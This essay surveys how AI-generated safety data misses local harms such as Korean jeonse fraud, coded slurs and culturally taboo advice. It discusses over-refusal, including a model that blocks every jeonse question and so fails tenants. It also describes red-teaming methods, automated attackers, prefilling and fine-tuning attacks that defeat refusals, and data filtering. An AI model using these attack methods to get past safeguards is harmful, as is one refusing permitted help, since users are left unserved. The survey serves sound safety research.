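# Safety data generated by AI models and the local harms it misses

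## What local harms are and how models come to write safety data

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from large amounts of text, and some of what they learn could help a person do harm. Developers train them further to refuse some requests and handle others carefully. This training uses examples of harmful requests, better and worse answers, and labels marking which is which. People can write these examples, but language models now write many of them. Model-generated safety data is material for safety training or testing in which a model produced the prompts (what users type in), answers, criticisms or labels. It may be weakest on harms that exist in one country or community and rarely appear in the text that model learned from.

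### Global and local harm

A global harm, such as instructions for making a bomb, is one that most places recognise as harm. A local harm is one whose form or meaning depends on one place, community, language or dialect. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) drew this distinction in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, when they paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts and mark each as global or local. On their account, a local harm takes some cultural or historical knowledge to understand, and it may target one group or be expressed in the vernacular. One of their Filipino prompts assumes that the Badjao should go without schooling. An outsider will notice that the question is hostile, but only a Filipino or someone who has read about the Badjao will know that they are an indigenous people whom the education system has left out.

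What counts as harmful can also change with the law. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 22 red teamers, people who deliberately attack language models to find their faults. They said that harmfulness depends on law, language and culture, and in some legal cases it was unclear whether the answer they had drawn out of a model counted as a failure. None of the 22 reported working with anyone from outside computer science on their red teaming.

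### Three kinds of local harm

Some local harms are misuses of a local institution. Under Korea's *jeonse* system, a tenant pays a large deposit instead of monthly rent. The landlord invests the deposit or earns interest on it, then returns the whole sum when the lease ends. Park (2026), in *Foreign victims shut out of Korea's 'jeonse' fraud relief efforts*, describes landlords who used several tenants' deposits to buy more properties with little money of their own, then could not repay them when the market weakened and new deposits stopped coming in. One family in Ansan had put down 140 million won, about $104,000, and learned from a notice that their home was going to auction. By 12 November 2026, the land ministry had recognised 42,039 victims under a special law that took effect in June 2023, according to 임 (2026), in *전세사기 피해자 누적 4만 2039명…피해주택 매입 1만 1542호*. Fraud is a crime nearly everywhere,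 but this form of it depends on *jeonse*. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *XL-SafetyBench*, a safety test for ten countries, point out that translating generic English prompts would not uncover it.

Other local harms are insults or incitement that only insiders recognise. A coded slur is an everyday word, inoffensive in the dictionary, that one community uses to demean people. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) gives a South-East Asian example in which speakers use the name of a common food for people of Asian descent who seem to have given up their own culture for a Western one. It also gives a Chinese word that is an obscenity in one sentence and high praise in another, so a list of banned words would block innocent speech and still miss the slur. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a test of safety checks on image generators, includes codes that aren't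 words, such as ink colours, strings of digits and an object whose presentation Indian case law treats as a caste insult. An insider code isn't necessarily harmful, however. One of the benchmark's East Asian entries is a number that stands for a date the censors suppress, and it is far from obvious that a model should treat it as harmful, since people use it to evade the censors.

Harm can also come from ordinary, well-meant advice that breaks a local taboo or law. Suppose a visitor to France asks what to bring a host as a thank-you, and the model suggests chrysanthemums. The French put chrysanthemums on graves, and The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, gives this as the main reason not to take them to someone's house. It dates the habit to 1919, when the country's leaders ordered flowers for every grave at the first commemoration of the armistice and chrysanthemums were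 among the few still in bloom. The custom is still current, and 20 Minutes' *Pourquoi met-on des chrysanthèmes sur les tombes à la Toussaint ?* (2026) explains it to French readers for All Saints' Day. The Shanghai government's *Learning guide to China's flower culture* (2024) also warns against giving chrysanthemums in China, where families use them to commemorate their dead, so a local harm can occur in more than one country.

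The wrong bouquet causes a little embarrassment, but bad advice on local law can do much more harm. Choi and colleagues include blasphemy, insults to the monarch and restrictions on photography among the sensitivities they test. Bad advice can also be physically dangerous, as in a case cited by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies. A model working in Hausa, a major West African language, recommended toxic local products as safe for people.

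The safe answer differs across these cases. A model should refuse to help someone plan a jeonse fraud. It should help someone choose flowers and mention any association with graves, which a dataset made up entirely of refusals would not teach it to do. With a coded slur, the right response depends on who is asking and why. A model should decline to write taunts for a bully, but it should explain the word to a parent who has found it in a child's messages. Choi and colleagues accordingly test resistance to malicious requests separately from awareness of local sensitivities.

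### From harmful prompts to a tested model

Pipelines vary by developer, but most have the same stages, and a model can replace people at nearly all of them.

Safety data starts with harmful prompts, which may come from red teamers or from the generator, the model that writes the safety data. The generator can work from a list of harm categories or reword prompts that people have written. Aakanksha and colleagues drew 100 human-written prompts per language, half global and half local, and had a model rephrase them to produce a safety set of 5,457 samples. *Anecdoctoring* (2025), a study of automated red teaming, describes open-source tools that use language models both to write the prompts and to score the answers, and notes that red teaming happens disproportionately in English.

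Next, one or more models answer the prompts. For a prompt about jeonse fraud, one answer might help the landlord, while another might be a refusal that explains what the law protects. People or models then sort the answers. A judge is a model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, and developers also use judges to pick the better of two answers. In self-critique, a model criticises and revises its own answer, and the revision becomes training data. Aakanksha and colleagues had two models answer each prompt and asked a third, GPT-4, which answer it preferred.

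The sorted answers are then used for training. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on chosen examples, adjusting its internal numbers so that the approved answer to each prompt becomes more probable. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Aakanksha and colleagues used both methods, and note that fine-tuning on the preferred answers shifts the model towards GPT-4's preferences. If the judge misses a local harm, for example by treating a coded slur as the name of a food, it may prefer an answer that repeats the slur, and training then makes such answers more likely.

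Many developers add a guard model, a separate classifier that screens prompts or answers. It needs its own training data, which models also write. Lemofouet and colleagues describe CultureGuard, a project in which language models generated safety examples for nine languages. A classifier filtered the examples and native speakers checked them before the guard model was trained on them.

The last step is testing, and the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers unsafely. If 30 out of 200 prompts draw an unsafe answer, the rate is 15%. Researchers define "unsafe" differently. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2025), whose *SEA* method trains models that take in images and sound, count the answers that a judge flags as unsafe. Choi and colleagues explicitly include answers that do no direct harm but give partial or indirect guidance. Attack success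 rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the scoring rules match.

A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless, so testers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. One way is to pair each harmful prompt with a similar harmless one. For example, a jeonse-fraud prompt could be paired with one from a tenant asking how to check a property's debts before paying the deposit. A model that refuses prompts because they mention "jeonse" would score well on the harmful half of the test but give the tenant no help. Neither measure catches the chrysanthemum failure, because nobody attacked the model and it refused nothing. Catching that failure requires a separate test of whether the model detects the problem.

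### Why developers give this work to models

Cost is the reason researchers state most plainly for having models write safety data. Aakanksha and colleagues call human evaluation expensive and cumbersome, and their native speakers produced about 900 prompts per language, too few for the training they planned. Data costs more when a model handles more than text, because each training example needs an instruction, an answer and a matching image or sound. Lu and colleagues point out that developers must rebuild the collection for every new kind of input. Their substitute is the synthetic embedding, a list of numbers optimised until the model treats it as an image, video or sound with chosen content. Making one takes at most 24 seconds on a single consumer graphics card and requires no photographer or annotator.

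The prompts and answers deal with suicide, sexual violence and ethnic hatred, and people have to write and read them, often for hours at a stretch. Giving most of this work to a model also spares them at least some of that exposure.

Most languages also lack enough people to do the work. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues lists insufficient preference data from native speakers among the causes of weak safety in languages with few digital resources. Safety research has done little to increase the supply. When Yong and colleagues surveyed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024, they found that even Chinese, the most studied language after English, appeared about a tenth as often as English. Expertise on local harm is also scarcer than fluency. Choi and colleagues relied on two native speakers per country, all of whom had lived there for at least 15 years and knew the relevant field.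 A developer who wants to cover fifty countries, some with several dialects, will be very tempted to ask a model instead.

Models often have the least training data about the places where human annotators are hardest to find. Using a model to fill a gap in Hausa data makes sense if it can write Hausa well and accurately describe the hazards that Hausa speakers face. Otherwise, the developer may get thousands of fluent examples about harms that English speakers worry about.

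### The assumption and who bears the risk

This gap would be tolerable if a model could not help cause harms it does not know about. Safety data could then leave those harms out.

This argument has some merit. A model with no information about how a jeonse contract works will presumably give poor advice on exploiting one. *SEA* rests on a related but narrower idea. Lu and colleagues reason that a training image of a bomb need not look like a bomb to a person, as long as the model recognizes it as one. They do not claim that harms the model has no information about are harmless. That claim would require the further assumption that only harms the model can recognize need safety data, which the chrysanthemum example already makes doubtful. A model with no information about French graves can still recommend the flower, and is more likely to do so because it lacks that information.

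If the assumption is false, much of the harm falls on people who may never have used the model. NewsTomato's *전세사기 피해주택 매입 1만호 돌파…누적 피해자 4만278명* (2026) reports that people under 40 make up 75.9% of the tenants recognised as jeonse-fraud victims in Korea. Some victims are foreign residents, who Park reports cannot get part of the relief open to citizens. Similarly, a bully can use a model's output against the targets of a coded slur even if they have never used a chatbot.

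Users can be harmed when a model misreads how they speak. *Going PLACES* (2026), a study of image generators in the Global South, notes that people in many of its countries mix a local language with English or French in everyday talk, and that language models often fail to interpret or moderate these mixtures correctly. Companies still sell to these users. In 2025, Yong and colleagues examined 24 top-ranking models whose developers had published a system report. Twenty had wide multilingual support, but developers reported multilingual safety training and red teaming for only five.

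## Does a model's ignorance of a harm prevent it from helping?

The assumption has a clear statement in research on unlearning, the removal of chosen knowledge from a trained model. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, sum up the promise of unlearning this way: if a model lacks a malicious capability, nobody can use it for the malicious purpose that goes with it. They then argue that the promise fails. Applied to local harms, the reasoning runs as follows:

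1. A model can help with a harm only if it has the knowledge that the harm requires.
2. A model whose training text barely mentions a local harm lacks that knowledge.
3. Therefore the model cannot help with that harm, and its safety data can leave the harm out.

Whether this argument works depends on what "knowledge" means. Shumailov and colleagues use the word for any information available to the model, including what the user types and what the model can look up. In that broad sense, premise 1 is reasonable but premise 2 is false, because a user can explain the harm to a model that saw little about it in training. If knowledge means only what training has stored in the model, premise 2 becomes plausible but premise 1 is false, since even a human translator who has never heard of a swindle can translate the swindler's letters.

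### Skill, local facts and recognition

A model can draw on three separate things when it helps with a local harm. General skill covers writing, planning and translating, which a model learns from all kinds of text. Local facts include how a jeonse contract works or what a food's name means as an insult. Recognition is the ability to tell that the result would hurt someone. A model may write excellent Korean but lack facts about housing deposits, or be able to define jeonse but fail to recognize a request that abuses it.

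Safety training depends mainly on the model recognizing harm. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) explains that this training leaves a model's capabilities in place and teaches it to use them selectively, depending on how legitimate and harmless a request appears. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, cites a similar view, in which safety fine-tuning adds a layer that suppresses existing capabilities. If the model sees nothing harmful in a request, nothing triggers that suppression. A gap in the training text can therefore remove the model's reason to refuse without removing its ability to help.

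A model can also fail to recognize a harm when it has the relevant facts. Choi and colleagues compared 200 short questions, in which the user was about to break a local norm, with 1,000 longer tasks that contained the same breaches as side details. Ten leading models of early 2026 pointed out the problem in an average of 83.2% of the short questions but only 49.9% of the longer tasks, and all ten did worse on the longer tasks. The models evidently had many of the relevant facts but often failed to apply them when the request was about something else.

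In the same tests, the models that identified fewer sensitivities also complied with more attacks, with a correlation of −0.74. This is weak evidence that refusal depends on recognition. Three models with downloadable weights account for most of the correlation, and among the other seven it was −0.27, which could easily be due to chance. The two scores also come from different kinds of prompts, so a model could fail to identify a mourning custom and still detect a fraud.

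### Four cases

How far ignorance protects anyone depends on which ingredients the model has to supply.

| Case | What the model has to supply | Example | Does ignorance prevent the help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm needs rare facts that only the model could supply | Local facts and skill | An outsider wants a community's coded slur and cannot find it elsewhere | Yes, while the facts stay out of reach |
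| The user or a search tool brings the facts | Skill | A landlord explains jeonse and asks for help with the paperwork | No |
| Nobody in the exchange sees the harm | Ordinary advice | A visitor to France asks what flowers to take to a host | No, and it makes the harm more likely |
| The model can derive the harm from harmless material | Skill and reasoning | A model that has learned how tenants lose deposits works backwards from the loss | No, unless the harmless material is missing too |

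The assumption holds only for the rare facts, and even there it comes with conditions.

### When only the model could supply the facts

The best evidence for the assumption comes from researchers who made models ignorant on purpose. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether a developer could release a model for anyone to download and modify without also giving out knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Training the model to refuse is little use here, because anyone who downloads it can train the refusals away, so they tried to keep the model from ever learning that knowledge.

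The researchers had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the unwanted topics. Their strict filter discarded training documents containing two or more of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. A looser version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which could let them back in. They then trained models from scratch with and without the filters. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

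Multiple-choice questions measured what the models had learned about biology that is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself. The test excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In one version, which never showed the model the options side by side, the filtered models scored no better than chance. The filtering did not appear to damage their general knowledge.

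O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The models were fairly small and had no chat training, and multiple-choice questions are a narrow test. Still, the result is strong evidence that real ignorance prevents a model from helping when a harm needs precise facts and the model is the only possible source of them.

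A model's ignorance of a local harm is rarely thorough, because nobody designed it. Current filters mostly target other things. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filters for personal data and for sexual and similar content, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future work. Any gaps in what a model knows about jeonse fraud or Hausa household hazards are accidental, and a few stray passages can be enough to fill them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) notes that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from short quotations scattered among them.

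### Filtering word by word

If one sentence in a long article contains an unwanted fact, filtering by document either removes the whole article or keeps the fact. To filter more exactly, Rathi and Radford use a classifier that labels individual tokens. They then either ignore the labelled tokens when updating the model or replace them with a blank marker.

They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it without damaging knowledge of biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and asked how much computing power an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally well. At the largest size, an ordinary model would need about 1/7,000 of the computing power to match a model trained with tokens blanked out, and about 1/30 to match one trained on filtered documents. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets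 of medical examination questions, and the gap between filtered and ordinary models widened as the models grew.

The refusal results bear more directly on local harm. After refusal training, the models trained with blanked-out tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests, even though their lack of medical knowledge might be expected to make them harder to train to refuse. Rathi and Radford think these models learn to separate words they have trained on from words they have not, which is easier than judging whether something is harmful.

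That ability is quite coarse. The researchers found that the filtered models' internal representations were poor at separating text on neurology from text on infectious disease. A model kept ignorant of Korean housing might likewise learn to refuse every question about jeonse, including the tenant's question about checking a property's debts, because it would have little basis for telling the tenant from the fraudster.

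Token filtering also needs labels, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls getting good labels at scale the critical challenge for data filtering. Rathi and Radford got theirs with the help of models far more capable than the ones they were training, and found that even a small rise in labelling errors made the filter noticeably less effective. Filtering more aggressively and training larger models could compensate, but this somewhat reduced the models' other abilities. For a coded slur in a regional dialect, there may be no stronger model that can recognize it. Somebody has to identify the harm before a filter can remove it, and a developer who has identified it can also write safety data about it.

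Token-level filtering makes a model more thoroughly ignorant of chosen subjects, and does so more efficiently, but it doesn't show that ignorance of a harm generally prevents a model from helping with it. Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models might learn from a few examples that slip through the filter, are supplied in the prompt, or are found with a search tool.

### When the user or a search tool brings the facts

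O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use the missing information when the prompt supplied it. They took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had a model write questions that non-experts would struggle to answer alone but would find trivial with the abstract in front of them. Without the abstracts, the models had to rely on what they had learned in training. With the abstracts, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered ones, so filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read and use them.

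Shumailov and colleagues had predicted this on theoretical grounds. They use the term "ununlearning" for teaching a model, through the prompt, something it has lost or never learned. They argue that a model that has unlearned a subject will, given the right prompt, answer roughly as the original model would have without that prompt. This holds even for perfect unlearning, since a model that was never trained on the subject can also learn it from the prompt. *Position* (2026) likewise states that a model cannot generate information missing from its initial training unless later training or the context supplies it. A search tool can supply that information without any effort from the user, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists online retrieval among the limits of what training alone can guarantee.

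Suppose a landlord wants to defraud tenants through jeonse and uses a model that has learned nothing about it. The landlord supplies the local facts, such as how the contract works and who the tenants are, and a search tool can add current rules and prices. The model uses its general skills to draft, organise, translate and adjust the tone. It can do all this without having learned about jeonse, but its ignorance removes the chance that it will recognise the harm to tenants.

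A landlord who explains jeonse to the model will sometimes give it enough to recognise the fraud, especially if the landlord openly asks how to cheat people, because models learn about fraud from many countries. (How well training on such general harms carries over to local ones is a separate, empirical question.) But the landlord chooses what to explain. A request for a polite letter about a deposit contains enough to write the letter and may contain nothing that looks like fraud to an outsider. Someone who knows the Korean market might ask how much debt the building already carries, but there is little to prompt a model without that background to raise the question.

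O'Brien and colleagues found that one safeguard, circuit breaking, stopped models from answering the biology questions even with the abstract in the prompt. Circuit breaking is additional training that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen material. But none of their defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. Circuit breaking also needs examples of the material to scramble, so it cannot cover a local harm that the developer has never heard of.

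### When nobody sees the harm

In the premises, "helping with a harm" suggests a user who wants to cause one. A visitor who takes chrysanthemums to a French host on a model's advice doesn't intend any harm, so there is no malicious plan for the model's ignorance to prevent.

*Mitigating Covertly Unsafe Text within Natural Language Systems* (Mei, Kabir and colleagues, 2022) covers advice that leads to physical injury although nothing in its wording sounds violent. One of its categories is "limited information", where a system overlooks a fact that makes its recommendation dangerous. For example, a system might suggest drinking lemonade from a copper vessel, which is unsafe because of a chemical reaction that the system has no information about. Local harms are often conditional in the same way as the paper's examples of advice that is dangerous only for certain people, such as almond milk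 for someone with a nut allergy.

A well-meaning user's prompt contains no signs of bad intent to alert the model, so the model has to bring up a hazard that the user has not mentioned. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a test of this ability called SAGE-Eval, built on 104 safety facts from authoritative health, safety and regulatory sources. In one example, a parent asks for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old. A good answer mentions the danger of choking, which a plain refusal would not tell the parent about. A companion set of harmless prompts identifies models that have just learned to refuse anything in the same subject area.

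A model with no information about choking would fail the cherry-tomato question every time, however well it had been trained to have good intentions. The Hausa answer that recommended toxic local products as safe is a local example of the same failure. When people ask in good faith, the danger comes from the model's ignorance, and safety data is one of the few places where a developer could supply the missing fact.

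### When harmless material is enough

A model may be able to work out a harm even if it has never seen a harmful text and its user explains nothing. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants a model to be unable to reason about tigers and removes the concept perfectly. The model still has the concepts of a cat, of being big and of being striped, because it needs them for other purposes, such as reasoning about zebras. It can combine them to reconstruct the concept of a tiger. Removing these concepts as well would damage the model's answers about zebras.

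That argument came without an experiment, but *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea in MedSafetyWorld, an artificial world where the researchers could control every fact a model learned. In this world, invented compounds lead, alone or in pairs, to invented health outcomes that are either safe or unsafe. Forward text goes from a compound to its outcome, and reverse text goes from an outcome to a compound that produces it. The paper counts only reverse text about unsafe outcomes as harmful, because it tells someone how to cause an injury. Forward text about unsafe outcomes counts as harmless, since patients need to know about side effects.

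The researchers trained small models, of 135 million parameters, from scratch on different versions of this material and then taught them to refuse harmful requests. All the models refused when asked directly, so the researchers attacked them in two ways. They either supplied the opening of the model's answer and let it continue, or fine-tuned the model further on harmless questions. They counted an attack as successful only if the model named a compound that actually caused the unsafe outcome.

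After the researchers filtered out every harmful text, the attacks still succeeded 30.60% of the time when the tester supplied the opening, and 43.20% of the time after the extra fine-tuning. The models had learned the compounds' effects from harmless text, and had learned from safe examples how to reason from an effect back to its cause. When the researchers rewrote the harmful texts as warnings, the attacks still succeeded 43.00% and 62.00% of the time, respectively. Both rates fell close to zero only when the researchers removed all mention of unsafe outcomes, but accuracy on safe questions then dropped from 73.46% to 53.89%.

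The experiment is small and its world is much simpler than real medicine or law, so its percentages are little guide to how any deployed chatbot would behave. The model also gave the harmful answers only under pressure. But the experiment does show that a model can produce harmful content that appears nowhere in its training data, and something similar could happen with local harms. News reports and advice for tenants describe the practices that led jeonse victims to lose their deposits, and tenants need this information. A capable model might start from the harmful result and work out a practice that would produce it. Removing the advice from the training data to prevent this would leave the model unable to help the people at risk.

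Li and colleagues prefer a method that leaves the facts unchanged and trains the model to recognize harm. They insert a short verdict, safe or unsafe, after each passage of the training text, so that the model learns to judge its own output as it writes. In MedSafetyWorld, this reduced the two success rates to 7.60% and 2.20%, with 75.00% accuracy on safe questions. In their experiments with real text, a separate safety classifier supplied the verdicts, so a local harm that the classifier missed would be marked safe in the training text.

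### Precise facts and general tendencies

Filtering works well for biology, but the evidence that it would work for hatred is less encouraging. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on text screened for many kinds of harmful content. They also rewrote harmful passages to explain the dangers and added model-written dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests. Together these measures cut the attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4%. But O'Brien and colleagues found that versions of this filtered model did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and that a series of examples in the prompt could still lead them to give harmful answers.

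O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on what is being filtered out. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training text, so removing that part can leave the model without the knowledge. Toxicity and a readiness to go along with harmful requests are tendencies that a model can show without any precise knowledge, and some exposure to bad material may even help it learn what to avoid. They offer this as a hypothesis that fits the results so far but has not been tested directly.

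Local harms often combine a precise fact with a very general tendency. In a coded slur, the fact is what the word means within one community, and the tendency is contempt for a group. The bully already knows the word and wants the model to write the taunts, which a model can learn to do from text in any language.

### How much does the help matter?

A defender of the assumption can accept all this and still argue that a model ignorant of a harm can help only people who hardly need it. O'Brien and colleagues raise this point about their own open-book test. If a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person could use the tool directly, so the model probably adds little. Similarly, the landlord in the example already understands jeonse better than the model does, and the bully already knows the slur.

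The defence is strongest when people lack the information they need to do harm, as may well be the case for biological weapons. For fraud and harassment, the main limit is often labour. A landlord who knows the scheme perfectly may still be unable to write tenants a convincing letter in a language they read comfortably, and some victims of jeonse fraud are foreign residents. A bully who knows one slur can quickly get a hundred versions of an insult from a model. The model saves time, helps the same plan reach more people and makes the writing more fluent, even if it hasn't learned the local facts in advance.

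The argument from speed and scale is plausible, but it is hard to say how much difference this makes in practice. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of AI for scams and fraud as well documented, but finds that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited. If that is true of fraud in general, estimates of housing-deposit fraud in a single country will be even harder to find.

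Poor language skills also provide some protection. A model that is weak in Hausa will give a malicious Hausa speaker clumsy or mistaken answers, and low attack success rates sometimes reflect only this. But a user who also knows English can easily get round that limit by asking in English and translating the answer. Bad answers also leave well-meaning users worse off, such as someone who wants to know whether a local product is safe to swallow.

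### Protection that shrinks as models improve

A model's failure to understand a harmful request protects people only until a better model arrives. Lu and colleagues tested models on requests whose harmful part was in a video. In many cases, the models answered safely because they had misread the video, and the researchers expect such videos to become more dangerous as models improve. Their results already give some idea of this effect. Qwen2-VL-7B answered unsafely 20.18% of the time when a generated video depicted the harmful subject, and 71.13% of the time when the video also displayed the subject as text at the end. The text certainly made the subject easier to identify, though it may also have weakened the model's safeguards in other ways.

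Local knowledge is likely to follow a similar course. A later model will usually have trained on more Korean and Hausa text and be better at using whatever the user or a search tool provides. Rathi and Radford found that larger models fell further behind on medicine, but their filter removed medical text at every model size. No such filter removes information about jeonse, and most people would not want one.

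A model's abilities may also grow unevenly. It could learn to write the landlord's letters fluently well before it can reliably notice what they are for, and the gap that Choi and colleagues found between short questions and embedded ones suggests that this is already happening to some extent. If safety data leaves out a harm because the current model is too weak to help with it, the data will be out of date when the next model can.

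A developer who wants to rely on a model's ignorance can at least test whether it stops the model from helping. The open-book test of O'Brien and colleagues is easy to adapt for this. A tester who knows the place makes the same request without the local facts in the prompt, with them, and with a search tool switched on. If the answers become useful to someone planning the harm once the model has the facts or can search for them, the harm belongs in the safety data.

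## Tracing the model's knowledge through generated prompts and self-critique

Once a developer decides that a local harm belongs in the safety data, the next step is to check whether the pipeline could have produced it. Information about the harm has to come either from a model in the pipeline or from somebody outside it. An auditor can find out which by marking every prompt, answer, criticism, label and written rule as "outside" if people wrote or collected it, "model" if a model produced it, or "seeded" if a model produced it by imitating human examples. Recording which model did each job also helps, because two steps that use the same model are likely to have the same gaps.

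### Red-teaming prompts written by a model

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated red teaming. One model wrote questions, the chatbot under test answered them, and a classifier flagged the offensive answers. The question writer and the chatbot were both versions of Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. The classifier was a smaller Gopher trained on an existing set of people's attempts to provoke chatbots.

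Apart from that set, the only outside input was a one-line instruction that opened a list of questions to ask someone. From this, Gopher wrote half a million questions, which drew 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7%. To get more provocative questions, the researchers then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. One version drew offensive replies over 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) describes repeating whatever has worked as a known weakness of the method, and adds that coarse lists of harm categories can leave out rare cases.

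Perez and colleagues warned that biases in the training text limit both the question writer and the classifier. They generated hundreds of thousands of questions, partly so that neglected subjects would turn up occasionally. But if the chance of a question about jeonse fraud is one in ten million, half a million questions have only about a 5% chance of including one. They also instructed the model to write about chosen subjects, and typically found an instruction that worked within a few minutes. This method could easily produce questions about jeonse, but only if somebody thinks of the subject. The auditor should then mark it as outside knowledge, even though a model wrote the questions.

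Automated red teaming is still in use. OpenAI tested the safeguards of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, against its latest internal automated attackers.

### Constitutional AI

At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had models write the answers, the criticisms and the harm labels as well as most of the prompts. The first stage is a loop:

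1. **Sample.** A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to draw out something harmful.
2. **Critique.** The researchers show the model its own answer and ask what is wrong with it, using a principle picked at random from a list of 16.
3. **Revise.** The model rewrites the answer in light of the criticism. The researchers ran steps 2 and 3 four times per prompt.
4. **Train.** They fine-tune a model on the revised answers.

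In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and another model picks the less harmful one according to one of the principles. These choices train a preference model, which then scores answers during reinforcement learning.

People wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts in the first stage, and a model wrote another 140,335 after seeing examples. The second stage added 491,142 model-written prompts, raising the model's share to about 94%. People also wrote the principles and some sample criticisms, but nobody labelled answers as harmful for training. Crowdworkers still judged the final models less harmful than models trained on human harm labels.

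An "outside" mark shows only where local knowledge could have entered. The human prompts came from crowdworkers, so an auditor would still need to ask where those workers lived and what they had been told to write about. The principles were the other place local knowledge could have entered, and Bai and colleagues say they chose them in a fairly ad hoc way for research. They thought a wider group should rework the principles and adapt them to the place where a model would be used.

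They also found that the criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, even though the revised answers were generally less harmful than the originals. Large models did about as well when asked to revise without criticising first. An improved answer is therefore poor evidence that the critic understood what was wrong, so an auditor checking for that understanding has to read the criticisms.

### Training on reasoning about a written policy

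Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can train that reasoning as well. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that starts with a safety policy written by people and prompts sorted into safety categories. A reasoning model receives each prompt with the part of the policy that covers the prompt's category, then writes its reasoning and an answer. A judge with access to the policy filters the results. The developers remove the policy from the remaining examples and fine-tune the model on them, so it learns to recall the rules on its own. They then train the model with reinforcement learning, using the same judge to supply the reward.

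The policy comes from outside the models, which produce the reasoning and answers and do the filtering. If a prompt about jeonse is labelled "fraud", the model receives the fraud policy and has to supply anything specific to jeonse from its own knowledge. The model that writes the examples can be different from the one being trained. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), stronger models taught weaker ones, and the larger teachers gave safer answers to the training prompts. A stronger teacher can add local facts that the student lacks, but the auditor should still mark them "model", because nobody has checked whether the teacher has the facts for a given place.

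The policy itself can include local facts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes Context Reasoner, a project whose developers collected regulatory standards for a model to reason about. Someone working on Korea could similarly supply tenancy law. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues combined existing safety datasets with policies they selected, and needed only 1,000 examples for their training set. So the amount of text need not be a great obstacle, but there may be no official document that covers a coded slur.

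### Guidelines that a model writes for itself

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*, left even the policy to the model. They focused on jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards, because new disguises appear faster than people update policies. They started with a small set of labeled prompts, half harmful and half harmless. The model wrote more prompts of both kinds and checked each one several times, keeping it only if most of the checks matched the intended label.

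The model then drafted a guideline from the original examples and tested it on 100 generated prompts of each kind. It revised the guideline four times, each time looking at up to eight harmful prompts it had failed to refuse and up to eight harmless ones it had refused. Finally, it scored all five versions on a separate set of generated prompts and kept the best.

The researchers tested three sizes of Qwen3, a Chinese family of models with downloadable weights, on two sets of jailbreaks. They scored each model by averaging the share of harmful prompts it handled safely and the share of harmless ones it answered. Adding a model's own guideline to its prompt raised this score by 20.0 to 45.5 percentage points for the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The 4-billion-parameter model gained only 6.9 and 16.6 points, and did better with a fixed prompt based on OpenAI's usage policies. With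 the 8-billion-parameter model's guideline, its score on one set rose from 77.6% to 92.8%, so its own guideline had evidently limited its score.

The model chose the same version as GPT-4o, an outside judge, in five of six cases. This is good evidence that a model can sometimes judge its own output on disguised requests whose harm it already recognises. The researchers also trained the two larger models to behave this way without the guideline, and these models kept gains of 13.3 to 14.1 points on one set. Attacks tailored to each model still succeeded 28% to 58% of the time against the best trained versions.

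The experiments did not test local harms, which the filter on generated prompts could remove. Suppose one of the original examples contains a food name used as a slur. That example goes straight into the first draft of the guideline. But variants the model writes are kept only if the model also votes that they are harmful, so if it treats the word as food, the variants are discarded. There are then no failures of this kind to guide later revisions.

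### Enlarging the training data of a guard model

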